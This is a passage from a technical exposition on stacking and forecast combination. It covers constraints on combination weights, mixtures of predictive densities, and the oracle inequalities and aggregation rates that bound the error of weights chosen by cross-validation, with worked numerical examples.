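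Mildly negative weights did even better for growth and unemployment, but nobody could have known in advance that −0.5 was a good limit. When Radchenko and colleagues used earlier data to choose the limit, the errors were within 0.03 of the convex ones. Capping the sum of the absolute weights, with the cap also chosen from data, did much better for one-year unemployment, with a ratio of 0.46. Non-negativity is therefore a good default for a large pool, but zero is not inherently the best limit.

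### What non-negativity costs

With error standard deviations of 1 and 2, the optimal weight on the worse forecast is negative at any correlation above their ratio of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8 the optimal weight on the better forecast is

w* = (4 − 1.6) / (1 + 4 − 3.2) = 1.33

which leaves −0.33 for the worse one. The combination has a variance of 0.8. The best convex weights are 1 and 0, with a variance of 1.0, so the constraint costs a quarter of the achievable variance.

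A negative weight helps here because the worse forecast tends to miss in the same direction as the better one, but by more. For every megawatt by which the better forecast misses, the worse one misses by an average of 0.8 × 2/1 = 1.6 megawatts in the same direction, plus some noise of its own. The optimal weight on the worse forecast is negative when this multiple exceeds one. If the better forecast is 100 and the worse one is 94, both are probably too low, and the optimal combination is 100 + 6/3 = 102.

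If the analyst keeps the weights of 1.33 and −0.33 and the correlation falls below about 0.69, the combination becomes worse than the better forecast alone. Estimation error is a smaller concern in this example. With 20 independent pairs of errors, the weight on the worse forecast has a standard error of about 0.15, which raises the expected variance from 0.80 to about 0.84, still well below the better forecast's 1.0.

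A simulation by Radchenko and colleagues also shows that the constraint can reduce accuracy when there are only two forecasts. They generated series in which each value tends to reverse the one before (an autoregression with coefficient −0.5) and combined two simple forecasts, using 30 observations to estimate the weight. The optimal weight on the worse forecast was −0.29, which gives a mean squared error of 1.107. Setting negative estimates to zero almost always left only the better forecast, which has an error variance of 1.25. Allowing weights down to −0.26 gave a mean squared error of 1.123. In their experiments, setting negative weights to zero was worse than leaving them alone for autoregression coefficients between −0.8 and −0.2, and better at −0.1 and −0.9. They prove that under fairly general conditions the best limit is the true optimal weight, but this is of little direct use because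 the analyst does not know that weight.

Non-negativity can also be seen as a correction to the estimated covariances. Zou and colleagues apply a result from portfolio theory by Jagannathan and Ma, which shows that the convex weights are the same as those obtained without the sign constraint from a modified covariance matrix. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the modification lowers the covariance from 1.6 to 1.0 and the worse forecast's variance from 4 to 2.8, so the implied correlation falls to 0.60. This moves the estimate in the right direction if the record overstated the correlation by chance, but makes it less accurate if 0.8 was correct.

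The same constraint makes many fitted weights exactly zero. When the best unconstrained weights include a negative one, the best permitted weights lie on the edge of the permitted region, where at least one weight is zero. Without the sign constraint, a weight would be exactly zero only by coincidence. Dropping a forecaster may increase the error very little. In the three-model example, allowing a negative weight reduced the error only from 0.742 to 0.739.

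In classification, the constraint seems to matter less. Ting and Witten stacked three classifiers on ten datasets with an intercept and free weights, with free weights alone, and with non-negative weights. On nine datasets, the error rates differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. On the tenth, which had only 368 cases, non-negative weights did slightly better, with an error rate of 15.2 percent against 15.8. Ting and Witten still preferred non-negative weights because they are easier to interpret. For one class in a dataset of digits, the free weights on the three classifiers were −0.29, 0.21 and 0.81, and the non-negative weights were 0.00, 0.13 and 0.65.

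These results do not contradict Breiman's. A classifier's prediction depends only on which class gets the highest score, so moderate changes in the weights often don't change it. Ting and Witten also combined only three models, built on different principles. Breiman stacked long sequences of regression trees and linear models that differed mainly in size, so collinearity was probably a much greater problem for him.

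### What summing to one does

If every base forecast has the same average as the outcome, a combination with fixed weights has that average multiplied by the sum of the weights. A sum of one therefore keeps it unbiased. With any other sum, the error of the combination has an extra term:

y − f = (1 − Σwᵢ)y + Σwᵢeᵢ

If the weights sum to 0.9, the combined forecast's error includes a tenth of the outcome. Zou and colleagues note, following Diebold, that this can make the combined errors correlated over time even when the individual models' errors are not. For example, when demand stays high for several weeks, the combined forecast will tend to be too low throughout those weeks.

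If the weights don't sum to one, the forecast also depends on where zero falls on the scale, unless an intercept compensates. Suppose two models both forecast 20°C and the weights sum to 0.9. The combined forecast is 18°C. In Fahrenheit, both models forecast 68°F and the same weights give 61.2°F, which is about 16°C.

Weights that sum to one cannot remove a bias that all the forecasts share equally. If every forecast is 3 megawatts too low on average, the combination will also be 3 megawatts too low, even if some weights are negative. If one forecast is 2 megawatts too low and another is 4 too low, weights of 2 and −1 cancel the bias, while convex weights leave it between 2 and 4. In the European survey, actual growth fell outside the range of all the one-year forecasts in 83 percent of periods, and unemployment did so in 37 percent. No convex combination could have matched those outcomes.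 These misses do not prove a lasting bias, because forecasters can all be too optimistic one year and too pessimistic the next.

Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, proposed dropping the constraint and adding an intercept:

y = a + w₁f₁ + … + w_M f_M + error

The intercept a absorbs any constant bias, so the weights no longer have to sum to one to keep the combination at the right level. On forecasts of quarterly hog prices, the regression with an intercept and free weights did better than both the one with free weights but no intercept and the usual one in which the weights sum to one. It did so both within the estimation sample and outside it. The in-sample result was inevitable, since least squares with more freedom can never fit the same data worse. Only the out-of-sample result is evidence about forecasting, and it concerns a single price series.

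Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restrictions can improve predictions by making the estimates more efficient. He found small gains from them on forecasts of American gross national product. Both results are plausible. With M forecasters, the full regression has M + 1 free parameters and the sum-to-one version has M − 1. The two extra parameters improve the combined forecast when the individual forecasts have a stable bias and the record is long.

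Zou and colleagues work out this trade-off for several sets of constraints. When some weighted sum of the forecasts gives the true expected outcome, tighter constraints generally mean more bias. They also show that the expected squared error has an upper limit with convex weights, but not with unconstrained weights or weights that only have to sum to one. This limit describes the worst case, so convex weights won't necessarily do better on a particular problem.

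An analyst can add an intercept and still keep convex weights by correcting each model's forecasts for their average held-out error before fitting the weights. This removes a shared bias and adds little variance, but it will make the forecasts less accurate if the bias has changed since the validation period.

Letting the weights sum to less than one can also improve forecasts. Chen and colleagues find, in both theory and experiments with nested least-squares models, that forcing the sum to equal one can make predictions worse. In their method the weights always sum to less than one, usually only slightly less, and this shrinkage contributes to the improvement they prove over selecting a single model. For example, suppose a model forecasts the deviation of demand from its long-run average. The predictable part of the deviation has variance 1, and the model estimates it with independent noise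 of variance 0.25. Using the forecast unchanged gives a mean squared error of 0.25 in the predictable part. Multiplying the forecast by 0.8 reduces this error to 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from shrinking the signal and 0.16 from the remaining noise.

Convex weights can produce the same shrinkage if the pool includes a forecaster that always predicts the long-run average. That forecaster gets a weight of 0.2 and the model gets 0.8. For a series with a stable average, adding this forecaster is a simple way to get the shrinkage while keeping both constraints.

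### Mixtures of predictive distributions

A probability forecast often takes the form of a density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability that the outcome falls there. A mixture averages the densities at each possible outcome:

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + … + w_M p_M(y)

The total area under a mixture of forecast densities is the sum of the weights, so the weights must sum to one. Non-negative weights ensure that the mixture never falls below zero. For example, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 on two normal densities with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2 give a negative density everywhere more than about 2.4 units from the mean. Some mixtures with a negative weight are valid, but only convex weights guarantee a valid density whatever the component densities are. Convexity is therefore close to a requirement when combining distributions, though it is optional for point forecasts.

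Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The stacker solves

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖpₖ,₋ᵢ(yᵢ) subject to wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

where pₖ,₋ᵢ is the density from model k fitted without observation i. Suppose model A gives densities of 0.40 and 0.01 to two held-out outcomes, and model B gives 0.10 and 0.20. The mean log scores are −2.76 for A and −1.96 for B. A mixture with a weight of 0.36 on A scores −1.80, better than either. Model A does badly alone because the score heavily penalises a forecast that treated the actual outcome as almost impossible. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) points out that the method does not require Bayesian models and works equally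 well with densities from maximum likelihood.

Squared error is not enough for this task because it ignores the shape of the distribution. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the candidates are eight normal distributions with means from 1 to 8 and the same variance. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the candidates with means 3 and 4 give a mean of 3.4, as do weights of about 0.66 and 0.34 on those with means 1 and 8. Both mixtures have the same squared error, although the first has a variance of 1.24 and the second 12.04.

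Yao and colleagues also compared stacking with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability of being the true model given the data. As the amount of data grows, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the closest candidate, here the one with mean 3. Stacking kept a mixture and had a better log score except in very small samples. Adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 gave that candidate more weight under Bayesian averaging and made the averaged forecasts worse. The copies left the stacked forecast essentially unchanged because they add no new mixtures, which makes stacking useful when a pool contains many near-duplicates.

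Even the tighter of the two mixtures, with a variance of 1.24, is wider than the true distribution. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that mixing tends to increase dispersion, and cites Hora's 2004 proof that a mixture of two different calibrated densities is never calibrated. A forecast is calibrated if outcomes fall below its 10 percent quantile 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other quantile.

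The variance of a mixture is the average variance of its members plus the spread of their means. By the ambiguity decomposition, the squared error of the combined mean is the average squared error of the members minus that spread. With the members' own errors and variances held fixed, more disagreement therefore makes the combined mean more accurate but increases the mixture's variance. If each member's stated variance matches its actual squared error, the mixture's variance is too large by twice the spread. For example, if two calibrated forecasts have equal weights and their errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the spread averages 0.25. The mixture then has an average variance of 1.25, while its mean has an error variance of only 0.75.

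Widening helps when the members are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this partly explains why mixtures succeed in practice. When the members are already calibrated, the mixture is too wide, and adjusting the weights cannot fix this, but transforming the mixture can. Their beta-transformed pool first mixes the cumulative probabilities, then passes the result through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. Setting both beta parameters to 1 leaves the mixture unchanged, and larger equal values make it narrower. The analyst estimates both parameters along with the weights, which is harder when the record is short. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that this pool is less widely used than the plain mixture.

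Bosch and colleagues average the quantiles instead of the densities. For two normal forecasts with standard deviation 1, this gives a normal forecast with standard deviation 1. That is narrower than the mixture in the example, at about 1.12, but still too wide for the actual error, at about 0.87. Using the same non-negative weights at every level also keeps the combined quantiles in order. If the weights vary by quantile, as in their best quantile stacker, the combined 90 percent quantile can fall below the 80 percent one even when each set of weights is convex.

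## What the oracle theorems guarantee

In statistics, an oracle is the choice that someone who knew the true distribution of the data would make from the available candidates. For stacking, the oracle is the set of weights with the lowest risk, and an oracle theorem bounds how much worse the fitted weights can do. Neither Wolpert nor Breiman proved such a theorem.

Wolpert supported stacking with an informal argument and two experiments. He argued that because selection is a special case of stacking, the usual reasons for trusting cross-validation apply to stacking "even more strongly". But he added in a footnote that "There are no guarantees, of course", since a finite sample cannot determine the function behind it. He also warned that a badly chosen stacker can do worse than the base models. Breiman added more experiments and discussed why non-negative weights work. Hansen and Racine (2012),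 in *Jackknife model averaging*, had the same idea independently and found the two earlier papers only after submitting their own. They remark that those papers "had no theoretical justification (only simulation evidence)".

The theorems grew out of the simpler problem of choosing a single candidate by cross-validation. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, trace the first results of this type to Devroye and Lugosi in 2001, Györfi and colleagues in 2002, and Dudoit and van der Laan (2003), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment*. Later in 2003, van der Laan and Dudoit proved a more general version in a working paper. Van der Laan and colleagues moved from choosing a model to choosing weights in their 2007 super learner paper.

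### Choosing one candidate by cross-validation

Suppose an analyst uses cross-validation to choose one of K forecasting methods, and each split holds out n₁ observations for testing.

No rule can predict the noise in the outcomes, so even the best possible rule has some risk. For squared error, that rule forecasts the average outcome given the predictors. A candidate's excess risk is its risk minus that of the best possible rule. An oracle inequality bounds the chosen candidate's excess risk by a multiple of the oracle's, plus a remainder that shrinks as the data grow.

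The main theorem of van der Vaart and colleagues, their Theorem 2.3, has an exponent p between 1 and 2. With p = 1 it becomes, for any δ > 0,

E r(k̂) ≤ (1 + 2δ) E r(k̃) + (1 + δ) × (16/n₁) × log(1 + K) × sup [B + (v/r)(1 + δ)/δ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- r(k) is the excess risk of candidate k when fitted on the training part, averaged over the splits.
- k̂ is the candidate with the lowest cross-validation error, and k̃ is the oracle's choice, the candidate with the lowest r(k).
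- E is the average over all the datasets that the analyst might have drawn.
- δ is a number that appears only in the theorem. The analyst does not set it, and the inequality holds for every positive value.
- B and v describe the centred loss, which is a rule's squared error on an observation minus the best possible rule's squared error on the same observation. If the centred loss is bounded, B can be its largest absolute value and v can be 1.5 times its mean square.
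- sup is the largest value that the bracket takes over all the rules the candidates might produce, where r is the excess risk of the rule in question.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The proof starts from the fact that k̂ has the lowest estimated risk. Write r̂(k) for the average centred loss of candidate k on the test data. The analyst cannot calculate r̂(k) without knowing the best possible rule, but subtracting that rule's error from every candidate leaves their order unchanged. So r̂(k̂) is no larger than r̂(k̃), and it follows that

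r(k̂) ≤ r(k̃) + [r(k̂) − r̂(k̂)] + [r̂(k̃) − r(k̃)]

The two brackets are errors in estimating risk. These errors would average zero for a candidate fixed in advance. But the analyst chose k̂ for its low estimated risk, which was probably due partly to luck, so the first bracket tends to be positive. The proof therefore replaces each bracket with the largest error among all K candidates. Once the training data are fixed, each error is an average over n₁ independent observations. By Bernstein's inequality, large errors are then exponentially unlikely, so the largest of K errors grows only with the logarithm of K.

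This argument alone gives a remainder that shrinks like 1/√n₁. The faster rate of 1/n₁ is possible because, under squared error, a candidate close to the best possible rule also has a centred loss that varies little. If outcomes and forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of r̂ is at most 2√(r/n₁). The proof subtracts δr from each candidate's estimation error and adds it back to the main terms, which raises the factor on the oracle's excess risk to 1 + 2δ. This leaves a typical error of 2√(r/n₁) − δr, which is at most 1/(δn₁) for every r. A smaller δ brings the factor closer to 1 but makes the remainder larger.

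### From choosing a model to choosing weights

Van der Laan and colleagues state two theorems. The first, taken from *The cross-validated adaptive epsilon-net estimator* (van der Laan, Dudoit and van der Vaart, 2006), is an inequality of the same kind for choosing one candidate. The second covers fitted weights and follows almost immediately from the first. If the weights can take only finitely many values, each possible set of weights defines a forecasting method, and fitting the weights by least squares on held-out forecasts amounts to choosing one of these methods by cross-validation.

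With n observations, V folds and a finite grid of weights, the second theorem is

E r(ŵ) ≤ (1 + δ) E min r(w) + C(δ) × V log n / n

Here r(w) is the excess risk of the combination with weights w, averaged over the V sets of models fitted during cross-validation. ŵ is the vector of fitted weights, and the minimum runs over the grid. C(δ) is a constant that depends on δ but not on n, and the paper gives no value for it. The number of grid points may grow as fast as a fixed power of n, so its logarithm is at most a constant multiple of log n. The factor V/n appears because each fold has n/V test observations.

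If the oracle's excess risk shrinks more slowly than log n / n, the remainder becomes negligible relative to it as the sample grows, and the ratio of the stacker's excess risk to the oracle's tends to one. For example, if the oracle's excess risk is 1/√n, the remainder is about 9 percent of it with 10,000 observations and 1.4 percent with a million, ignoring constants. Both the working paper and the journal version misprint the condition, stating that the oracle's excess risk divided by log n / n must tend to zero instead of infinity.

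If the oracle's excess risk shrinks as fast as log n / n or faster, the theorem guarantees only that the stacker's excess risk shrinks at least as fast as log n / n, not that the ratio tends to one. The oracle's excess risk shrinks this fast when one base forecaster is a correctly specified model with a fixed number of coefficients, because that model's excess risk is proportional to 1/n.

Restricting the weights to a grid has little effect on accuracy. With five forecasters and steps of 0.05, rounding the best convex weights to a nearby grid point changes a forecast by at most 0.06 when all the forecasts lie between 0 and 1. The mean squared error changes by at most 0.06², or 0.0036, because at the best weights a small shift in weight among the models in use has no first-order effect on the error. Van der Laan and colleagues show that, with a sufficiently fine grid, the same theorem holds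 for continuous weights.

The theorem also allows other second stages with a fixed number of parameters, provided that the combined forecast stays within the range of the outcomes. Convex weights meet this condition whenever the base forecasts do, but unrestricted weights may not. The theorem as stated does not cover van der Laan and colleagues' own simulations, where they fitted unrestricted weights with an intercept to outcomes with normally distributed noise. *Model Averaging under Flexible Loss Functions* (2025) proves asymptotic optimality for cross-validated weights under a wider range of losses, including asymmetric ones that penalise under-forecasting more than over-forecasting.

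### What the conditions leave out

All of these results assume that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The proof relies on this assumption to make the test observations independent of the training data and of one another, but electricity demand on successive days is not independent.

The loss must also be bounded, or the noise must at least have thin tails. Van der Vaart and colleagues allow normally distributed noise if the forecasts are bounded. They handle unbounded forecasts by adding a penalty, which squares the logarithm of K in the bound. These theorems do not cover heavy-tailed outcomes, such as some financial returns.

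The theorems require each test set to contain a substantial share of the data. Dudoit and van der Laan derive their asymptotic results for test sets that grow without limit, and van der Vaart and colleagues assume that the test set size n₁ is at least a fixed fraction of the sample size n. Both conditions exclude leaving out one observation at a time, so the theorems do not apply to the version of stacking that Wolpert described.

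The inequalities concern models trained on part of the data, so they do not strictly cover the final refit on all the observations. Refitting normally helps, but the theorem does not rule out a model that behaves erratically on the full sample. Van der Laan and colleagues close this gap only in the limit, by letting the number of folds increase slowly with the sample size. The theorem does cover averaging the forecasts of the models from each fold instead of refitting, because the squared error of an average never exceeds the average squared error.

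The factor above one applies only to excess risk, so it loosens the bound less than it would if it applied to the whole error. Suppose the best possible rule for forecasting demand has a mean squared error of 30, in squared megawatts, and the oracle's weights have 34, which is an excess risk of 4. With δ = 0.5, the theorem of van der Vaart and colleagues bounds the stacker's mean squared error by 30 + 2 × 4 = 38, plus the remainder. Doubling the whole error would have given 68. Still, a bound of 38 would allow the stacker to do worse than a base forecaster whose mean squared error is 35.

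The oracle's accuracy is limited by its candidates. For example, convex weights cannot remove a bias that all the base forecasts share, so the theorem holds even if the stacker keeps that bias. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore recommend including every sensible method available. Adding methods loosens the theorem's bound only slightly, because the remainder grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, although each addition makes the grid of weights much larger.

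The oracle's weights are at least as good as the best single model, but the fitted weights have no such guarantee in a finite sample. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on combining estimators. They argue that this work shows the combination does not do much worse than an oracle, but does not explain why combining should improve on selection.

### Putting numbers in the bound

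Van der Vaart and colleagues give explicit constants, so it is possible to calculate the remainder. Take outcomes and forecasts between 0 and 1. Write y for the outcome, f for the forecast and g for the forecast of the best possible rule. The centred loss is

(y − f)² − (y − g)² = (g − f)(2y − f − g)

It lies between −1 and 1, so B = 1. The second factor is at most 2 in size, so the mean square of the centred loss is at most four times the mean of (g − f)², which is the excess risk r. Multiplying by 1.5 gives v ≤ 6r. With δ = 0.5, the ratio (1 + δ)/δ is 3, and the remainder is

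1.5 × 16 × (1 + 6 × 3) × log(1 + K)/n₁ = 456 × log(1 + K)/n₁

With ten candidates and 100 test observations, log 11 is 2.40 and the remainder is about 10.9. But excess risk cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative.

Fitting weights involves many more candidates. With five forecasters and weights in steps of 0.05, the analyst can divide the 20 units of weight among the models in 24 × 23 × 22 × 21/24 = 10,626 ways. The table gives the remainder for this and other cases.

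| Candidates | K | Remainder, 100 test observations | Remainder, 10,000 test observations | Test observations needed for a remainder of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten single models | 10 | 10.9 | 0.11 | 109,000 |
| Five forecasters, steps of 0.05 | 10,626 | 42 | 0.42 | 423,000 |
| Five forecasters, steps of 0.01 | 4,598,126 | 70 | 0.70 | 700,000 |
| Eleven forecasters, steps of 0.05 | 30,045,015 | 79 | 0.79 | 785,000 |

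The remainder grows logarithmically with the number of candidates, so going from ten candidates to 30 million multiplies it by only about seven. The problem is the constant of 456.

Even a remainder of 0.01 still corresponds to a typical distance of 0.1 from the best possible forecast, or a tenth of the full range. If demand ranges from 60 to 160 megawatts, squared errors on the 0-to-1 scale are multiplied by 100² to convert them to squared megawatts. The remainder of 0.11 for ten models and 10,000 test observations then becomes about 1,090 squared megawatts, equivalent to a typical miss of 33 megawatts, which is too large to be informative for a forecaster whose typical error is 6 megawatts.

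For cross-validation, n₁ is the size of one fold. Ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 observations produces 1,000 held-out forecasts, but the bound uses n₁ = 100 because the proof limits the errors in each split separately and does not use the averaging across splits. Two folds would give n₁ = 500 and a remainder of 2.2 for ten candidates, but the benchmark would then be models trained on only half the data.

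Other values of δ do not help much:

| δ | Factor on the oracle's excess risk | Constant in the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 9,809 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1,179 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 456 |
| 1 | 3 | 416 |

No choice of δ brings the constant below about 415, but a more careful calculation of v does. If we average the square of the second factor over the outcomes instead of taking its largest value, v is at most 2r, and the constant for δ = 0.5 falls from 456 to 168. With ten candidates and 100 test observations, the remainder is then 4, which is still too large to be useful.

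### Why a useless bound does not mean a poor forecast

An upper bound of 11 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1 gives no information about how well cross-validation works. The true excess risk could be 0.5 or 0.001. Most of the 11 comes from the method of proof, as a simpler argument makes clear. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded, independent quantities is likely to stray from its mean. Applied directly to squared errors between 0 and 1, it limits the expected value of the largest of K estimation errors to

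√(log K / (2n₁))

This is 0.11 for ten candidates and 100 test observations. The argument involves two such errors, one for the chosen candidate and one for the oracle's choice, so the chosen candidate's risk exceeds the oracle's by at most 0.21 on average. That is about a fiftieth of the earlier remainder, and the oracle's excess risk is multiplied by one instead of two. The guarantee is still weak, because always forecasting 0.5 has an excess risk of at most 0.25.

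The remainder with the constant of 456 is the smaller of the two only above about 260,000 test observations. Theorem 2.3 is therefore mainly useful for showing how quickly the extra error from selection shrinks in large samples. It was not designed to predict the error with 100 observations.

The bound is also loose because it treats the candidates as unrelated. Van der Vaart and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder "can be pessimistic" for this reason. A grid of weights is an extreme case. Weights of 0.60 and 0.40 on two forecasts give nearly the same combined forecast as weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the base forecasts differ by 0.1, the combinations differ by only 0.005. Their estimated risks will be too high or too low together, so thousands of neighbouring candidates provide far fewer separate chances for a lucky result than their number suggests. Van der Vaart and colleagues note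 that sharper methods can use these relationships, and that in principle the error added by choosing among candidates need not grow with their number.

Cross-validation can also compare two models much more precisely than it estimates the risk of either one. In *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, Wager (2019) studies a simple setting in which cross-validation is asymptotically uninformative about the expected test error of any given rule but still selects the better rule consistently. The largest part of the error in the risk estimate is the same for both models, so it cancels when they are compared.

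For example, suppose demand equals a predictable part plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. One model always forecasts 2 megawatts above the predictable part, and another always forecasts 1 megawatt above it. Their true mean squared errors are 29 and 26. With 100 independent test observations, the standard errors of the two estimates are about 4.1 and 3.7, larger than the difference of 3 between the models. But the same noise enters both models' errors, and most of it cancels when we subtract one squared error from the other. The estimated difference has a standard error of 1.0, so cross-validation would pick the better model more than 99 percent of the time.

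The centred loss in Theorem 2.3 already exploits some of this cancellation, which is how the proof reaches the 1/n₁ rate, but the large constants hide the benefit at ordinary sample sizes. Finding out how stacking performs with a few hundred observations requires experiments.

### Leave-one-out weights when every model is wrong

Hansen and Racine cover leave-one-out cross-validation, which the multi-fold theorems exclude. They fit convex weights on leave-one-out (jackknife) predictions by minimising the same quadratic form wᵀSw as ordinary stacking. For least-squares models, computing these predictions requires no refitting, because an observation's leave-one-out error equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h. Here h is the observation's leverage, which measures how strongly it pulls its own fitted value towards itself. An observation with a residual of 4 and a leverage of 0.2 has a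 leave-one-out error of 5.

Write μᵢ for the average outcome given the predictors of observation i, and μ̂ᵢ(w) for the weighted average of the models' fitted values, using models fitted on all n observations. The average squared error of the combination is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̂ᵢ(w))²

This measures the distance from the best possible forecasts at the predictor values in the sample, so it does not include the noise in the outcomes. Hansen and Racine prove that, as n grows,

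L(ŵ) / min L(w) → 1 in probability

where ŵ is the set of weights fitted by leave-one-out cross-validation and the minimum is over all the permitted weights. The same holds when the expected value of L given the predictors replaces L itself. For any small margin, say 1 percent, the chance that the fitted weights do worse than the best weights by more than that margin tends to zero.

Unlike the super learner theorem, this result has no factor above one and applies to models trained on the full sample. It also allows the noise to be larger for some observations than for others, which earlier theorems on weighted averages of models did not. However, it gives no bound for any particular sample size. It covers only estimators whose fitted values are linear in the outcomes, such as least squares, ridge regression and many smoothing methods, which excludes gradient-boosted trees and neural networks.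 The observations must again form a random sample, although Hansen and Racine regard time-series models as a natural use of their method.

Their proof also restricts the weights to multiples of 1/N for a fixed whole number N, and requires the noise to have finite moments up to order 4(N + 1). With weights in steps of 0.05, N is 20 and the noise must have a finite 84th moment. Normal noise meets this requirement for any N. Noise from a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom has no finite moments of order five or above, so it fails the requirement even for N = 1, when the weights can only be zero or one. Hansen and Racine consider the grid an artefact of the proof and use continuous weights in practice. Another condition limits how many models of the same size the pool may contain, but a nested sequence of models can be any length.

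The most important condition is that n times the expected squared error of the best combination tends to infinity. This rules out any pool that contains a correct model with a fixed number of coefficients. Such a model, with d coefficients and noise variance σ², has an expected squared error of σ²d/n, so n times its error stays at σ²d as n grows.

The condition is needed because estimating the weights adds error, and the ratio tends to one only if this added error becomes small relative to the oracle's error. Suppose, for illustration, that the added squared error is 1/n. The table compares two pools under this assumption. In the first, every model is wrong and the oracle's error shrinks like 1/√n. The second contains a correct model with two coefficients and a noise variance of 1.

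| Observations | Oracle's error, all models wrong | Ratio | Oracle's error, one model correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.0002 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.000002 | 1.5 |

The pool with a correct model has the smaller error in every row, even after including the error from fitting the weights. It fails the optimality criterion only because the oracle's error shrinks as fast as the error from fitting the weights. The super learner theorem has the same weakness, since its ratio tends to one only when the oracle's excess risk shrinks more slowly than log n / n.

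Fang, Yang and Tian describe a similar division in *Cross-validation for selecting the penalty factor in least squares model averaging*, for methods that choose weights by penalising the size of each model. A penalty factor of 2 is usually preferable when every candidate omits something that matters. When the candidates include the true model, a factor of log n achieves asymptotic optimality but a factor of 2 does not. Hansen and Racine found that, when the noise had constant variance, their leave-one-out weights performed almost the same as weights from Mallows's criterion, which uses a factor of 2. This is consistent with the requirement that every model be wrong.

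Most forecasters can accept that condition, since no one expects exponential smoothing or a regression with a dozen predictors to be the exact process behind electricity demand. But the guarantee may then be modest. Suppose a fixed pool of misspecified models leaves a squared error of at least 0.05 however long the record. The condition holds because n × 0.05 tends to infinity. The ratio therefore tends to one, and the stacker's error approaches the best that those models can achieve together, which is never below 0.05.

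## The statistical cost of choosing weights, and when stacking provably beats selection

Aggregation theory bounds the difference between a fitted combination's excess risk and the oracle's. An analyst can use such a bound to judge how much accuracy might be lost by fitting the weights on 60 observations, which can't be worked out from knowing only that a ratio tends to one.

Juditsky and Nemirovski (2000), in *Functional aggregation for nonparametric regression*, studied how to use noisy observations to find an estimate nearly as accurate as the best convex combination of M given functions. They suggested building the candidates on part of the data and combining them on the rest, which amounts to stacking with a single validation set. Chen and colleagues remark that researchers in this field seem not to have known of Wolpert's and Breiman's work.

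Tsybakov (2003), in *Optimal Rates of Aggregation*, distinguished three targets: the best single candidate, the best convex combination and the best linear combination, whose weights can be any numbers. For each target, he defined the optimal rate as the smallest remainder that any method can guarantee in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2007), in *Aggregation for Gaussian regression*, give these rates for fixed candidates, which do not depend on the data used to combine them. The table shows the rates as multiples of the noise variance σ², and their values for n = 60.

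| Target | Remainder divided by σ² | M = 5 | M = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single candidate | log M / n | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Best convex combination | the smaller of M/n and √(log(1 + M/√n)/n) | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Best linear combination | M/n | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A more accurate target is harder to match. Suppose one forecast is always 0, another is always 1, and the outcomes have a mean of 0.55 and a noise variance of 1. The better forecast has an excess risk of 0.45², or about 0.20, while a combination that gives it a weight of 0.55 has none. With 100 observations, least squares sets that weight to the observed average, and the combination's excess risk is about 0.01. Selection picks the worse forecast when the observed average is below 0.5, which happens 31 percent of the time and adds 0.10 to the excess risk. Selection therefore has an excess risk of about 0.23.

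Selection therefore does worse than its oracle by 0.03, about four times the log(2)/100 that the table's formula gives. Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Rigollet and Tsybakov that no rule restricted to picking one candidate can match the best candidate at the log M/n rate in the worst case, so attaining that rate requires a mixture. The cross-validation inequality of van der Vaart and colleagues has a similar remainder for selection, but only with a factor above one multiplying the oracle's excess risk.

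### What a larger pool costs

For a small pool, the convex remainder is σ²M/n, the usual error from estimating M regression coefficients. For a large pool, it grows much more slowly with M, because an average of a few forecasters can approximate any convex combination. If all the forecasts lie between −L and L, averaging m forecasters drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the best weights, adds at most L²/m to the expected squared error, as Juditsky and Nemirovski show. The stacker then only has to search among averages of m forecasters, which adds an error of roughly m log(M/m)/n. A larger m reduces the first error and increases the second, and the best choice of m gives a total of order √(log M/n). Greedy ensemble selection also builds averages of this kind.

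Suppose the noise in electricity demand has a standard deviation of 5 megawatts, and the forecasts vary by a similar amount. Ignoring constants, fitting weights on 60 observations adds about 2.1 squared megawatts of error with five forecasters and 4.1 with thirty. The 25 extra forecasters are worth adding only if they reduce the mean squared error of the best combination by at least 2 squared megawatts. Unrestricted weights would add 12.5 with thirty forecasters, so the convex constraint matters much more in the larger pool.

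The threshold of 2 is only a rough guide because the constants are unknown. Juditsky and Nemirovski give an explicit bound for one method, 8√(2e log M) × L(2L + σ)/√n. With L = σ = 1, five candidates and 60 observations, the bound is 9.2, which exceeds 4, the largest possible squared distance between two forecasts that lie between −1 and 1. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing pools than for predicting errors.

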